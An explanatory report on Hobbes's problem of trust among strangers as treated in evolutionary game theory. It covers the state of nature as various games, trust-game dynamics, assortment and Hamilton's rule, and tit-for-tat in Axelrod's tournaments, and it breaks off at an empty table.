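# Evolution of cooperative dispositions among strangers: Hobbes's problem in evolutionary game theory

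## What is Hobbes's problem, and how does evolution restate it?

Political philosophers, economists and biologists all study cooperation among strangers. Two strangers could both gain from exchanging help or goods, but often one has to act first and may get nothing back. The risk is small where courts and police enforce agreements. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that without such a power the first party has no assurance of a return, so people need a government strong enough to make them keep their word. Much of the later writing on cooperation starts from his argument.

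Evolutionary game theory restates Hobbes's problem in terms of behaviors that spread or die out in a population according to how well the agents who follow them do. Two dispositions matter here. An *initiating disposition* is a tendency to cooperate first, before the other party has given any evidence of cooperating. A *reciprocating disposition* is a tendency to return cooperation. The question is whether such dispositions can appear, spread and last in a population that also contains *opportunists*, agents who benefit from others' cooperation but do not return it when they would do better not to.

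### The argument of *Leviathan*

Hobbes begins chapter 13 of *Leviathan* by arguing that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and wit, but even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with allies. Because their abilities are similar, they have equal hope of getting what they want, so when two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to band together and take it, perhaps along with his life. Hobbes calls the resulting mistrust *diffidence*. He thinks the most reasonable protection is *anticipation*, which means striking first and continuing to master others until no one left is powerful enough to be a threat.

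Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake, and they make matters worse because those who would be content within modest bounds cannot survive for long on defence alone. But Hobbes has already derived anticipation (striking first) from diffidence (distrust) before he introduces them. The result is what Hobbes calls war, which need not involve much fighting. Just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days, war is a known readiness to fight for as long as nobody has assurance to the contrary.

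In chapter 14, Hobbes defines a covenant as a contract in which at least one party performs later and is trusted in the meantime. In the state of nature (life without a common power), a covenant that neither side has yet performed becomes void on any reasonable suspicion, because "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will performe after". Hobbes thinks words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger, so whoever performs first delivers himself to his enemy. But the suspicion must rest on something that arose after the covenant was made, because a fear that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from performing.

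Hobbes considers that people might keep their word without a sovereign because they take pride in never needing to break it. He sets this aside because he thinks such generosity is too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth, command or pleasure. He does not explain why this disposition should be rare.

The other half of the problem appears in chapter 15, where a character called the Foole asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes limits the question to cases in which the other party has already performed, or in which some power can force him to. He replies first that whether an act is reasonable depends on what one could foresee, so a breach that happens to turn out well may still have been foolish. He also argues that nobody survives a condition of war without confederates. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks such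 breaches reasonable, so no group that unites for defence will take him in or keep him except by mistake, and he cannot sensibly rely on such mistakes for his survival.

This is a good reply to a Foole whose breach becomes known to people he will need later. It is much weaker against one who cheats in secret, or who cheats a passing traveller and will never need the traveller or anyone the traveller might tell. Hobbes assumes that the dangers of the state of nature make confederates indispensable, and that the breach itself makes the breaker's character public. If either assumption fails, his reply no longer settles the Foole's question.

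A less famous passage on gratitude, also in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, deals with gifts rather than contracts. Hobbes says that someone who receives a free gift ought to make sure the giver has no reasonable cause to regret it. He thinks people give in the hope of some good to themselves, and if they see that this hope will come to nothing, there will be "no beginning of benevolence, or trust". So nobody will start cooperating unless enough people are disposed to return the benefit.

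### Which game is the state of nature?

Since the 1960s philosophers have tried to model Hobbes's argument as a game, specifying the players, their options and what each player gets from every combination of choices. They have disagreed about which game it is, partly because they were modelling different things. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, separates three problems that earlier writers treated as one: pre-emptive violence, the keeping of covenants, and the founding of a state. Hobbes derives war from the first, and Eggers considers covenant-keeping a minor part of the overall case against anarchy. He also points out that some conflicts in chapter 13 concern goods that two people cannot share, so no cooperative outcome exists. The problem of the first performer is therefore only part of what Hobbes was worried about, but it is the part that concerns cooperation, and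 it arises wherever one party must trust another.

David Gauthier (1969) and John Rawls (1971) interpreted the state of nature as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. This reading explains how sensible people can end up in a condition they all regret, but it gives fear no role, since a player would defect even if he were certain that the other would cooperate. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) make this objection in *Unravelling into war* and add that Hobbes's modest men, unlike the players in this game, would rather have peace than a one-sided victory.

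In the 1980s, Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton modelled Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma that the same people play repeatedly, so that reputation matters. Kavka noted, for instance, that a man who attacks first shows himself to be especially dangerous and gives others a reason to get rid of him early, so striking first is not always as safe as Hobbes makes it. But in this model war is guaranteed only if the players know which round is the last, because they then reason backwards from it and defect throughout. Otherwise, peace and war are both among many possible equilibria (states in which no player can do better by changing only his own choice). Hampton explained war by arguing that people overlook the long run. Her explanation depends on people misreading their situation, and Schaefer and Sohn find no such claim in Hobbes.

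In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, Moehler (2009) treats lack of trust as the central problem. In his game, a player gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 0 if both defect and −2 for cooperating with a defector, so the best response to cooperation is to cooperate. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p expects 4p − 2(1 − p) from cooperating and 3p from defecting, which are equal at p = 2/3. If p is below 2/3, he defects, even though he would much prefer mutual cooperation.

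The assurance game fits chapter 13 of *Leviathan* well but chapter 14 rather badly. If one player moves first and the other sees the move, the second gets 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting. He therefore cooperates, as Moehler himself accepts, and a first mover who knows this can safely cooperate too. Schaefer and Sohn object that war breaks out in the assurance game only because the players can't talk or take turns. The Foole is also missing from Moehler's state of nature and appears only later, within society, where the sovereign has to deal with him. There an undetected cheat gains 6 and a detected one ends with −2, so a 3/8 chance of detection lowers the expected value of cheating to 3, below the 4 from mutual cooperation. This explains well how enforcement can work without catching everyone, but it places the temptation to cheat within society, whereas the first performer in chapter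 14 has to worry about it in the state of nature.

In another group of models, people differ in what they want and are unsure which type they face. Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or Peace?*, models anarchy with moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, and dominators, who most want to exploit it. His agents have no common knowledge of their situation and learn from experience. In his simulations, peace can hold without dominators, but even a tiny share of them leads the population into war. Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, deduces that uncertainty about the other player's type leads to war even where most people prefer peace. According to Schaefer and Sohn, Chung's proof requires either a substantial number of dominators or people who value their own lives without limit. They doubt the second assumption because Hobbes wrote that a sufficiently painful life can make death seem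 a good.

Schaefer and Sohn's own model shows how little distrust it can take to ruin cooperation. Two people play for money. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. A modest person's satisfaction is her own money minus α times the gap between the two players' money, where α measures how much she minds inequality and only she knows it. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 3 − 3α to her, and cooperating is worth 2, so she prefers mutual cooperation if α is at least 1/3. But the other player may defect, so she cooperates only if the probability that the other will cooperate is at least 1/2 + 1/(6α). This minimum is 1 when α = 1/3, 5/6 when α = 1/2, and 2/3 when α = 1.

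If α is spread evenly over the population between 0.2 and 1, one person in six falls below 1/3 and will defect whatever happens. Everyone can work this out, so nobody expects more than 83 percent of people to cooperate. That is too few for those with α below 1/2, so they defect as well. This leaves 62.5 percent, but even the most modest person requires 67 percent. Cooperation therefore collapses through the players' reasoning alone, before any of them meet. If they could see each other's α, about 69 percent of pairs could cooperate.

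The collapse requires some people who defect unconditionally but no dominators, though Schaefer and Sohn concede that some readers will call these unconditional defectors dominators. It also requires that all players be rational and that this be common knowledge. Schaefer and Sohn show that some cooperation can survive if the population includes enough very modest people.

### The first performer plays a trust game

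In most of these games both players choose at once, but in Hobbes's covenant one party performs first and the other then does or does not. *The Resurgence of the Foole* therefore reads the covenant as a sequential prisoner's dilemma, to which Hobbes's answer is fear of the sovereign inside the state and fear of destruction outside it. Two simple games are enough to state the problem with numbers.

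In the *donation game* each player may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. Let b = 3 and c = 1. Your own payoff is then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting saves you 1 in either column, and mutual cooperation still beats mutual defection by 2.

The *trust game* is the same exchange made in sequence. The first mover decides whether to pay 1 so that the second receives 3. If he does not pay, the game ends and both get 0. If he pays, the second mover decides whether to return the favour on the same terms. Both end with 2 if the second mover returns it; otherwise the second mover keeps the 3 and the first is left with −1.

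Suppose the first mover puts the chance of a return at p. Starting then has an expected value of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p exceeds 1/3, or in general c/b. The "assurance" he needs in this game is therefore well short of certainty. Hobbes's first performer may be risking his life, in which case c is enormous and almost no p is high enough. The second mover needs no such estimate, because the first has already moved and the choice is between 3 and 2. A second mover who cares only about the payoff of this one encounter keeps the 3. A first mover who expects this keeps his 1, and neither gains anything.

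Performing first and performing second call for different dispositions, and Hobbes treats them differently. He excuses the first performer in chapter 14 and holds the second to his word in chapter 15. On Moehler's reading, a person in the state of nature is bound to act on a contract only if he can be sure of the other's part, as he can when the other has already done it. Hobbes's reasonable man is therefore disposed to reciprocate cooperation but not to initiate it. In a population of such men, everyone would be willing to return a favour, but no one would do the first one, because nobody knows that the others are like himself.

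An agent may also start cooperation when moving first and return the benefit when moving second, start but keep the benefit, or do neither. If we treat "cooperativeness" as a single trait, we miss these differences and the possibility that selection acts separately on starting and returning.

### From what is rational to what spreads

The readings above concern what a rational person with certain desires would do. Hobbes needed to know this because he wanted to justify a sovereign, so Moehler holds that standard game theory suits him better than evolutionary game theory. He thinks the evolutionary kind better suits David Hume, who wanted to explain how existing institutions arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* likewise includes the emergence, existence and stability of particular moral norms among the things game theory can be used to explain. Putting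 Hobbes's problem in evolutionary terms therefore changes what an answer would tell us. It would explain how trust could arise and last without a sovereign, but it would not settle whether anyone has a reason to be trustworthy, because a disposition can spread among people who have no view on that question.

Still, the change raises a question that the rational-choice models leave open, which is where the proportions of different types of people come from. Schaefer and Sohn take the spread of α in the population as given, as Chung does the share of dominators and Hobbes the rarity of people too proud to break their word. Eggers comes close to asking the question when he remarks that first performers in the state of nature will often be betrayed, will change their strategy after enough betrayals, and so will further reduce the already small number of covenants. This is in effect an evolutionary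 argument, since behaviour that does badly becomes rarer, and its growing rarity changes how well other behaviour does.

The payoffs in such an argument are material. They represent whatever makes a strategy spread, which need not be what the agents want. An agent may sincerely prefer peace to plunder, as the modest people in Schaefer and Sohn's model do, but that preference will still become less common if those who hold it regularly receive lower payoffs.

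Selection of this kind may be genetic or cultural. In the genetic case, a payoff is a contribution to the number of surviving offspring, children inherit their parents' strategies, and change takes generations. In the cultural case, people copy those who are doing better, and a habit can spread through a market or a school within weeks. The same equation can describe both. For example, if people occasionally compare themselves with someone picked at random, and switch to a better-off person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff, the average change follows the same rule as simple reproduction. But people also copy the majority or the famous, and they can copy only what they notice. So a result about payoff-driven selection applies to human culture only to the extent that people imitate success.

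### Why unconditional cooperators lose

The rule is known as the *replicator dynamics*: a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Take a large population that plays the donation game, with a share x of unconditional cooperators and the rest defectors, and let pairs form at random. Then:

- a cooperator earns 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1
- a defector earns 3x
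- the population average is x(3x − 1) + (1 − x)3x = 2x

Cooperators earn 3x − 1 and the population average is 2x, so the cooperators' share, x, changes at the rate x[(3x − 1) − 2x] = −x(1 − x). This is negative for every x between 0 and 1, because defectors always earn exactly 1 more than cooperators. The ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time, and this rate doesn't slow as everyone's payoff declines. Cooperators therefore go from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent in a little over nine units of time, while the average payoff drops from 1.98 to 0.02.

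*Invasion* is the growth of a strategy that starts rare in a population playing something else. Defection invades a population of cooperators because a lone defector earns 3 where the others earn 2. Cooperation does not invade a population of defectors, since a lone cooperator earns −1 where the others earn 0. An *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS) is one that, once common, does better than any rare alternative and so resists invasion. Formally, S is an ESS if, for every other strategy T, either S earns more than T against S, or the two earn the same against S and S earns more than T against T. In the one-shot donation game, defection is an ESS because it meets the first condition, while unconditional cooperation meets neither.

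The proof depends on random matching, under which cooperators and defectors meet cooperators, and so receive help, equally often. They differ only in that cooperators lose 1 by giving help. Suppose instead that a cooperator's partner helps with probability p and a defector's partner with probability q. Cooperators then do better if 3p − 1 > 3q, that is, if p exceeds q by more than 1/3. This threshold is c/b, which was also how confident the first mover in the trust game had to be of a return. Here it is how much more likely cooperators must be than defectors to receive help, whether or not anyone is aware of the difference.

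### Who counts as a stranger

The factors that could make p larger than q depend on the kind of strangers involved. A stranger is a partner with whom one has no history at the first meeting. This definition doesn't specify what happens afterwards or what one can find out beforehand.

New neighbours have no shared past but may well meet again. If their *continuation probability* w is 0.9, each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another between the same two people, so they will play ten rounds on average, and each can respond to what the other did earlier. Other strangers may never meet again but still know something about each other, either from their faces or from what they have heard. Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on this kind of knowledge, since it relies on future confederates hearing of the breach. So does Gauthier's later theory of rational dispositions, in which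 people can partly see what sort of person they are dealing with. Repeated meetings and knowledge of this kind can also occur together, as in a village.

In the hardest case, travellers meet once on a road, know nothing about each other and leave no report of the meeting. Their conduct cannot depend on a partner's past or affect their own future, and random matching keeps p and q equal. If they play the donation game, the calculation above shows that cooperators do worse. The trust game is less clear-cut because, in a population where nobody makes the first move, a traveller who would return a favour never receives one and so earns exactly what an opportunist earns.

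## Can trust spread among strangers who meet once and know nothing?

Suppose these travellers come from a large population and play the trust game in random pairs, with chance deciding who moves first. Let x be the share of people who start when they move first, and y the share who return the favour when they move second. A starter meets a returner with probability y and an opportunist with probability 1 − y.

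As before, starting earns 3y − 1 on average, so it pays only if y is above 1/3. Returning costs a second mover 1, but only when the first mover has started, so it costs x on average. If people who start are neither more nor less likely than others to return, the two shares change at the following rates, apart from a common factor that affects only the speed:

- starters: x(1 − x)(3y − 1)
- returners: −xy(1 − y)

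Returners become less common whenever anyone starts, however many returners there are. Starters gain only while more than a third of people are returners. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that (1 − x)y(1 − y)² stays constant, which gives the whole path. If half the population start and half return, starters first rise to 58 percent, because half of all favours are returned at first. Starters then decline towards zero, but about 7 percent of people would still return a favour if anyone did them one.

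Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices*, derive equations of the same form and conclude that trust always dies out in a large, randomly mixed population. They add that investment falls throughout, which is not quite right, since under their own equation it can rise temporarily while enough second movers reciprocate.

### Trustworthiness that nobody tests

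Once nobody starts, people who would return a favour earn the same as people who would keep it. Selection favours neither, so their shares of the population change only through *neutral drift*, the accidents of who happens to have more children or imitators. Unlike defection in the donation game, "never start, never return" is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, because a person who would not start but would return, like Hobbes's reasonable man, does just as well in a population that follows it.

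Drift has no tendency in either direction, so the chance that returners eventually make up the whole population equals their present share. At 7.3 percent, their share after the collapse just described, they have a 7.3 percent chance of taking over and a 22 percent chance (0.073 divided by 1/3) of reaching one third before they die out. Both figures assume that nobody starts in the meantime. If an occasional experimenter does start, each opportunist he meets gets 3 and each returner gets 2, which pushes the returners' share down again. Drift is also slow in large populations.

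If returners do drift above a third, a few starters can spread. The constant above shows how far they get before opportunists bring them down:

| Returners when the first starters appear | Starters at their peak | Returners left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 27% |
| 50% | 16% | 19% |
| 70% | 57% | 7% |
| 90% | 94% | 1% |

A more trustworthy population attracts more starters, which exposes its returners to more competition from opportunists. So trustworthiness is lowest after the largest booms. Most booms are probably small, because starters begin to gain as soon as returners pass one third.

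Drift can matter even when first movers are starting exchanges, if selection among second movers is weak. Lim (2020), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters*, simulates 50 investors and 50 trustees who copy only people in their own role. An investor can hand over any part of one unit, the amount triples, and the trustee can return any fraction of the tripled amount. When payoffs influence copying equally in both groups, the most common trustee strategy is to return nothing. When payoffs influence copying ten times as strongly among investors as among trustees, the most common state is full investment with nearly full return.

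The explanation again involves a threshold of one third. Weak selection lets trustees' habits vary widely, and investors, who adapt faster, invest heavily when the fraction returned exceeds 1/3 and withdraw when it falls below. Over time, trust and return are only moderate on average. The effect also requires the strength of selection on trustees, multiplied by their number, to be below about 1, so it fades in a large population unless payoffs hardly matter to trustees. Tarnita (2015), in *Fairness and Trust in Structured Populations*, considers the case where payoffs hardly matter to anyone. Some trust and some trustworthiness then become more common than they would be by chance, but when the investment is tripled, the most common strategy is to invest everything and return nothing.

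### What simulations of the one-shot game show

Bicchieri, Duffy and Tolle (2004), in *Trust Among Strangers*, simulated the one-shot game with slightly different payoffs. The first mover has 1 and can keep it or send it. If he sends it, it becomes 3, and the second mover either returns 1.5 or keeps everything. The first mover therefore gains 0.5 or loses 1 by sending, so sending raises his average payoff only if more than two thirds of people return 1.5. Each player has one of four strategies, which combine trusting or not trusting with returning or not returning. After each round, the discrete replicator rule multiplies each strategy's share by its average payoff divided by the population's average payoff.

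They ran this rule for 1,000 rounds from each of 27 starting mixes. When each strategy started with a quarter of the population, trust disappeared within about ten rounds. By the end, 88 percent neither trusted nor returned, and 12 percent would have returned but did not trust. In another run, trust spread and then collapsed. That run began with 97 percent who would return but not trust and 1 percent of each other type, so 98 percent were trustworthy at the start, but 93 percent ended up neither trusting nor returning.

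A few runs ended differently, but only because the starting mix lacked a type that could have changed the outcome. When 99 percent would return but not trust and 1 percent would do neither, nothing changed, since nobody trusted. When 99 percent both trusted and returned and 1 percent trusted but kept, everyone ended up trusting and nobody returned. Bicchieri and her colleagues then added a little random variation in every round so that no strategy could vanish. The population now settled, from any starting point, near 86 percent who did neither, 12 percent who would return but not trust, and 1 percent for each of the two trusting types.

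Kumar, Capraro and Perc (2020), in *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, also found that trust disappeared. In an average of 5,000 runs with 500 agents, it was gone after about 40 steps, though about 15 percent of agents would still have returned half of the tripled investment. Because drift tends to leave a small population with a single type, that 15 percent may partly reflect a minority of runs in which every agent ended up trustworthy but nobody invested. In a version for groups, Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki (2018), in *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics*, found that trusters die out if even the smallest share of players is untrustworthy at the start.

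Bicchieri and her colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about trust among strangers, because they also let the same two players meet for several rounds. Players can then stop trusting a partner who has cheated them, either for good or after one more chance. With sixteen strategies in equal shares, non-trusters still won when the game lasted one or two rounds. At three rounds the outcome changed abruptly, and in longer games all the survivors trusted and returned. About 90 percent of them would stop trusting a cheat, and the rest trusted unconditionally. When most of the population neither trusted nor returned at the outset, the change came only at ten rounds, which is the average length of a relationship when w = 0.9. Players in these longer games are strangers only in the first round. Bicchieri and her colleagues conclude that among people who meet only once, those who "take what they can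 and leave do the best".

Later modellers have mostly sustained trust by adding something to the one-shot game. *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (2026) lists reputation, punishment, exclusion and regulation among these additions. Each either gives people information about a partner or lets someone act on a breach of trust.

### Trust when the supply of good partners is fixed

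Courtois and Tazdaït (2011), in *Learning to trust strangers*, show that trust can last in a one-shot game without any of these additions. Buyers meet suppliers at random, know nothing about them and decide whether to trust them. A proportion p of suppliers are good, meaning that for them the satisfaction of honouring a buyer's trust outweighs the money they could make by cheating. The rest do better by cheating. With the payoffs used here, a buyer gains 2 from trusting a good supplier and loses 1 from trusting a bad one, so a buyer who trusts gains on average if p is above 1/3. In that case, the only evolutionarily stable outcome is that all buyers trust, good suppliers deliver and bad ones cheat.

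This is the same threshold that starters face in the trust game, but here trust lasts because Courtois and Tazdaït hold p fixed. They explicitly leave the evolution of trustworthiness for later work. A good supplier gets satisfaction but earns less money, 2 from each trusting buyer compared with a bad supplier's 3. If suppliers imitate whoever makes more money, or if dishonest firms expand faster, good suppliers fall from 90 percent to one third in about 2.9 units of time once all buyers trust. Buyers then start losing money and stop trusting.

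The assumption is reasonable over short periods. Buyers may learn within months whom they can trust, while honesty may depend on upbringing or law and change over decades. Courtois and Tazdaït mention an experiment in which recent immigrants behaved by the standards of their home country and gradually adopted those of their new one. Their model fits that kind of adjustment well. It explains how people come to trust when those around them are trustworthy, but not what makes those people trustworthy.

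They also study people who both buy and sell, and who either trust and honour trust or do neither. Honouring trust lowers a person's payoff as a seller by 1, while trusting raises their payoff as a buyer by 3p − 1, so doing both is worthwhile if p is above 2/3. Even people with no preference for honesty then behave honestly. But this works only because the model excludes people who trust when buying and cheat when selling. Anyone who did so would gain the 3p − 1 without losing the 1. Wang and colleagues object in general to tying the two roles together, since people can change their conduct in one role without changing it in the other.

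In some models, the supply of trustworthy people sustains itself, but these models relax the condition that strangers know nothing about each other. In *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008), people can give up some of their payoff to monitor each other's cooperative tendencies. In *Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust* (Manapat, Nowak and Rand, 2013), investors sometimes know something about a trustee beforehand.

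### Meeting one's own type

So far pairs have formed at random. *Assortment* is the degree to which agents meet their own type more often than random matching would produce. Return to the donation game, with a share x of unconditional cooperators. Suppose that with probability r an agent's partner is certain to be of the agent's own type, and that otherwise the partner comes from the population at random. Then:

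- a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x
- a defector's partner cooperates with probability (1 − r)x

The difference is r, whatever the value of x. Cooperators do better than defectors when the difference exceeds c/b, so they spread if **rb > c**, which here means r above 1/3. The condition is the same whether cooperators are rare or common, so enough assortment can start cooperation as well as maintain it.

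Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who derived it in the 1960s for help among relatives. In his version, r measures relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. With b = 3 and c = 1, a disposition to help siblings can spread if they are full siblings but not if they are half-siblings. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, stresses that the rule follows from the correlation alone, and that kinship is only one way to produce that correlation.

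Skyrms argues that every successful account of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma either changes the payoffs, so that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, or makes the pairing of acts non-random. With perfect correlation, a cooperator always receives the payoff of mutual cooperation and a defector that of mutual defection. He finds correlation in kin selection, group selection, repeated play, and interaction with neighbours or through networks. His general claim is close to arithmetic, so it is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish whether any given mechanism produces enough correlation, and Skyrms says that some will not.

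In the trust game, assortment affects starting and returning differently. Suppose a few people who both start and return appear among people who do neither. Over one turn in each role, they earn 4 with their own type and −1 with anyone else, for an average of 4r − (1 − r) = 5r − 1. They can invade if r is above 1/5. This threshold is lower than the one for cooperators in the donation game, because a returner gives up nothing until somebody has done him a favour.

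But someone who starts and then keeps can invade people who start and return if r is below 1/3, because he earns 5 − 3r over the two roles and they earn 4. Once people like him are common, they earn 2 each, and a person who neither starts nor returns earns 3(1 − r), which is also more if r is below 1/3. Between 1/5 and 1/3, trust can begin but opportunists can always undo it. Above 1/3, people who start and return resist both kinds of opportunist.

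### Where could strangers get assortment from?

An r of 1/3 requires strong assortment. If cooperators are 1 percent of the population, a cooperator must meet another cooperator in about 34 percent of meetings, while a defector meets one in fewer than 1 percent. Random pairing in a small group produces slightly negative assortment, because nobody can be paired with himself. In a group of 11, r is −0.1.

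Shared origin is the most plausible source. Two people who have never met may have inherited or learned the same disposition if they come from the same place. Skyrms discusses a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith in which field mice settle in haystacks at random, breed there for several generations and scatter when the farmer clears the field. Defectors gain on cooperators within any mixed haystack, but haystacks founded by cooperators produce more mice. Two mice from the same haystack are more likely to behave alike than two mice from anywhere in the field, even if they have never met. If three equally successful founders settle a haystack, two of its mice picked at random have only about a one in three chance of sharing a founder, so r is no more than 1/3 and cooperation does not spread under the rule above. With two founders, r is about 1/2 at first.

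Neighbourhoods can work in a similar way. Wang and colleagues placed first and second movers on a grid in a chessboard pattern. Each agent played with its four neighbours and copied from the nearest agents in its own role. When investments were tripled, trust survived if trustworthy second movers returned 40 percent of what they received, but died out if they returned 20 or 60 percent. At 20 percent, investors lose money. At 60 percent, trustworthy second movers keep too little to compete with untrustworthy ones. At 40 percent, trustworthy second movers surrounded by investors do better than untrustworthy ones whom nobody trusts, so other second movers copy them, and investment then spreads to the places where they have settled.

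This result depends on details of the model. Kumar and colleagues used the same kind of grid but gave every agent a strategy for both roles, and trust died out. It survived only on networks in which a few agents had very many links, and then mainly for small investments. Tarnita calculates that assortment, or meeting one's own kind more often, also has a modest effect. When payoffs have little influence, it favours strategies that both trust and return but does not change which strategy is most common. The agents on these grids also play with the same few partners throughout, so they are closer to neighbours than to strangers who meet once, even though they don't use what they learn about each other.

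Travellers could in principle sort themselves without recognising anyone, if cooperators tend to use the same roads or visit the same fairs. But opportunists gain most where cooperators gather, so unless something keeps them away, they will go there too and r will fall. It can even become negative if opportunists seek out cooperators more actively than cooperators seek out each other. Signals of trustworthiness or the freedom to leave a bad partner might keep opportunists out, but both require people to learn something about the person they meet.

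Repeated meetings can produce correlation without assortment of types. Skyrms's example is tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Even if tit-for-tat players meet defectors as often as everyone else does, they cooperate with each other in every round and with a defector only in the first.

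## When does it pay to cooperate first?

Suppose now that two strangers may meet again, and that each can recognise the other and remember what he did last time. Cooperating at the first meeting is still risky, because neither knows anything about the other, but if it succeeds, both can benefit many times over. The biologist Robert Trivers based a theory of help between unrelated individuals on this idea in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971).

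Trivers imagines a drowning man who has a one in two chance of dying unless a passer-by jumps in. The rescuer has a one in twenty chance of drowning, in which case both die. If the two never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing from the risk. But if the rescued man one day does the same for him, each has exchanged a one in two chance of death for about one in ten. A rescue cuts the drowning man's risk by 45 percentage points, nine times the 5 points it adds to the rescuer's.

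The rescued man would do better still by never returning the favour. Trivers argued that selection works against such a cheat if the people he cheats stop helping him and he loses more from this than he saved by not helping them. Trivers therefore expected reciprocal help in species whose members live long, stay in one area and depend on one another, because they have many chances to help the same partner. He left open how likely partners must be to meet again for selection to favour helping, and how the first helpers could prosper among individuals who return nothing.

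### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A program earned 5 points in a round for exploiting its partner, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Fourteen people entered, and each program played 200 rounds against every other. Anatol Rapoport's program, tit-for-tat, won and was also the simplest entry.

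Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament to see whether anyone could do better. It drew 62 entries from experts and computer hobbyists, according to his summary on the University of Michigan's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, and tit-for-tat won again.

Tit-for-tat won without ever scoring more than the partner it was playing. In the donation game, a tit-for-tat player finishes either level with his partner or 4 points behind, depending on whether he has answered the partner's last defection with one of his own. Tit-for-tat had the highest total because it cooperated profitably with many different partners, while more devious programs often got into long exchanges of defection. Most of the other successful programs were "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that never defects first. In this report's terms, nice programs have an initiating disposition.

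Axelrod also ran a version of his tournament in which successful programs became more common from one round to the next. Programs that exploited others did well at first, then declined as the programs they could exploit disappeared. Programs that never defected first but retaliated against defection became the most common.

These results depended on which programs the experts had entered. Many of them returned cooperation, so a program that cooperated first soon found good partners. In Hobbes's state of nature, the first performer can't count on meeting such partners, and the tournaments don't show how he would fare among people who always defect.

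### When tit-for-tat resists defectors

In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, Axelrod (1981) analyzed Hobbes's problem mathematically, asking when cooperation can emerge "without central authority". In the same year, he and William Hamilton, the biologist who formulated Hamilton's rule, applied the analysis to organisms from bacteria to primates in *The Evolution of Cooperation*.

In a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a relationship lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 per round, or 20 in total on average. A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, and his partner ends with −1. Two constant defectors each earn 0.

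If everyone else plays tit-for-tat, a defector earns 3 while the others earn 20. In general, tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)/(1 − w) with each other, and a defector earns b against them. Tit-for-tat does better if b − c > b(1 − w), which simplifies to **w > c/b**. A player who cooperates with a tit-for-tat player loses c now and gains b in the next round, which occurs with probability w, so cooperating is worthwhile when wb exceeds c.

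With these payoffs c/b is 1/3, and w must exceed it, so relationships need to last only a little more than one and a half rounds on average. In the one-shot game, cooperators needed the same c/b as an extra chance of receiving help. In the repeated game, a player's own cooperation produces that extra chance, because his partner copies his moves.

A cleverer opportunist might defect, cooperate once to win back his partner's cooperation, and then defect again. *The role of decentralized punishment*, a chapter put online by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives his payoff as (b − wc)/(1 − w²), or about 11.1 here. This is far more than he would get from constant defection but well below the 20 from mutual cooperation. This strategy beats mutual cooperation only if w is below c/b, so the condition does not change.

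Against tit-for-tat, no strategy does better than the best of these three: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating between the two. A tit-for-tat player copies your last move, so in each round you face a player who is about to either cooperate or defect. If defecting is your better move against a player about to cooperate, you will face one about to defect in the next round. You must then either keep defecting or accept a lower payoff in that round to restore cooperation.

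The two kinds of opportunist are equally dangerous only because payoffs in the donation game are benefits minus costs. With Axelrod's tournament payoffs, tit-for-tat resists constant defection if w is above 1/2 but resists alternation only if w is above 2/3.

### How tit-for-tat gets started

Constant defection is also stable. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns −1 while they earn 0, however large w is, because none of them will cooperate in the second round. Cooperating first can pay only if he also meets other tit-for-tat players.

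Let x be the share of players who use tit-for-tat, while the rest defect and pairs form at random. A tit-for-tat player earns 20x − (1 − x) = 21x − 1 on average, and a defector earns 3x. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if x is above 1/18, or about 5.6 percent, and dies out if x is below that.

Axelrod and Hamilton showed that even a much smaller number of cooperators can succeed if they form a cluster, so that they meet each other more often than random matching would produce. Suppose a fraction p of their meetings are with each other, and the cluster is so small that hardly any defector meets a cooperator. The cooperators then earn 21p − 1 and the defectors earn 0, so the cooperators spread if p is above 1/21, or 4.8 percent. This threshold is slightly lower than 1/18 because most defectors never get the chance to exploit a cooperator. Axelrod's tournament payoffs also happen to give 1/21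 when w = 0.9.

Both thresholds fall quickly as relationships get longer:

| w | Average rounds | Share needed under random matching | Share of meetings needed within a small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
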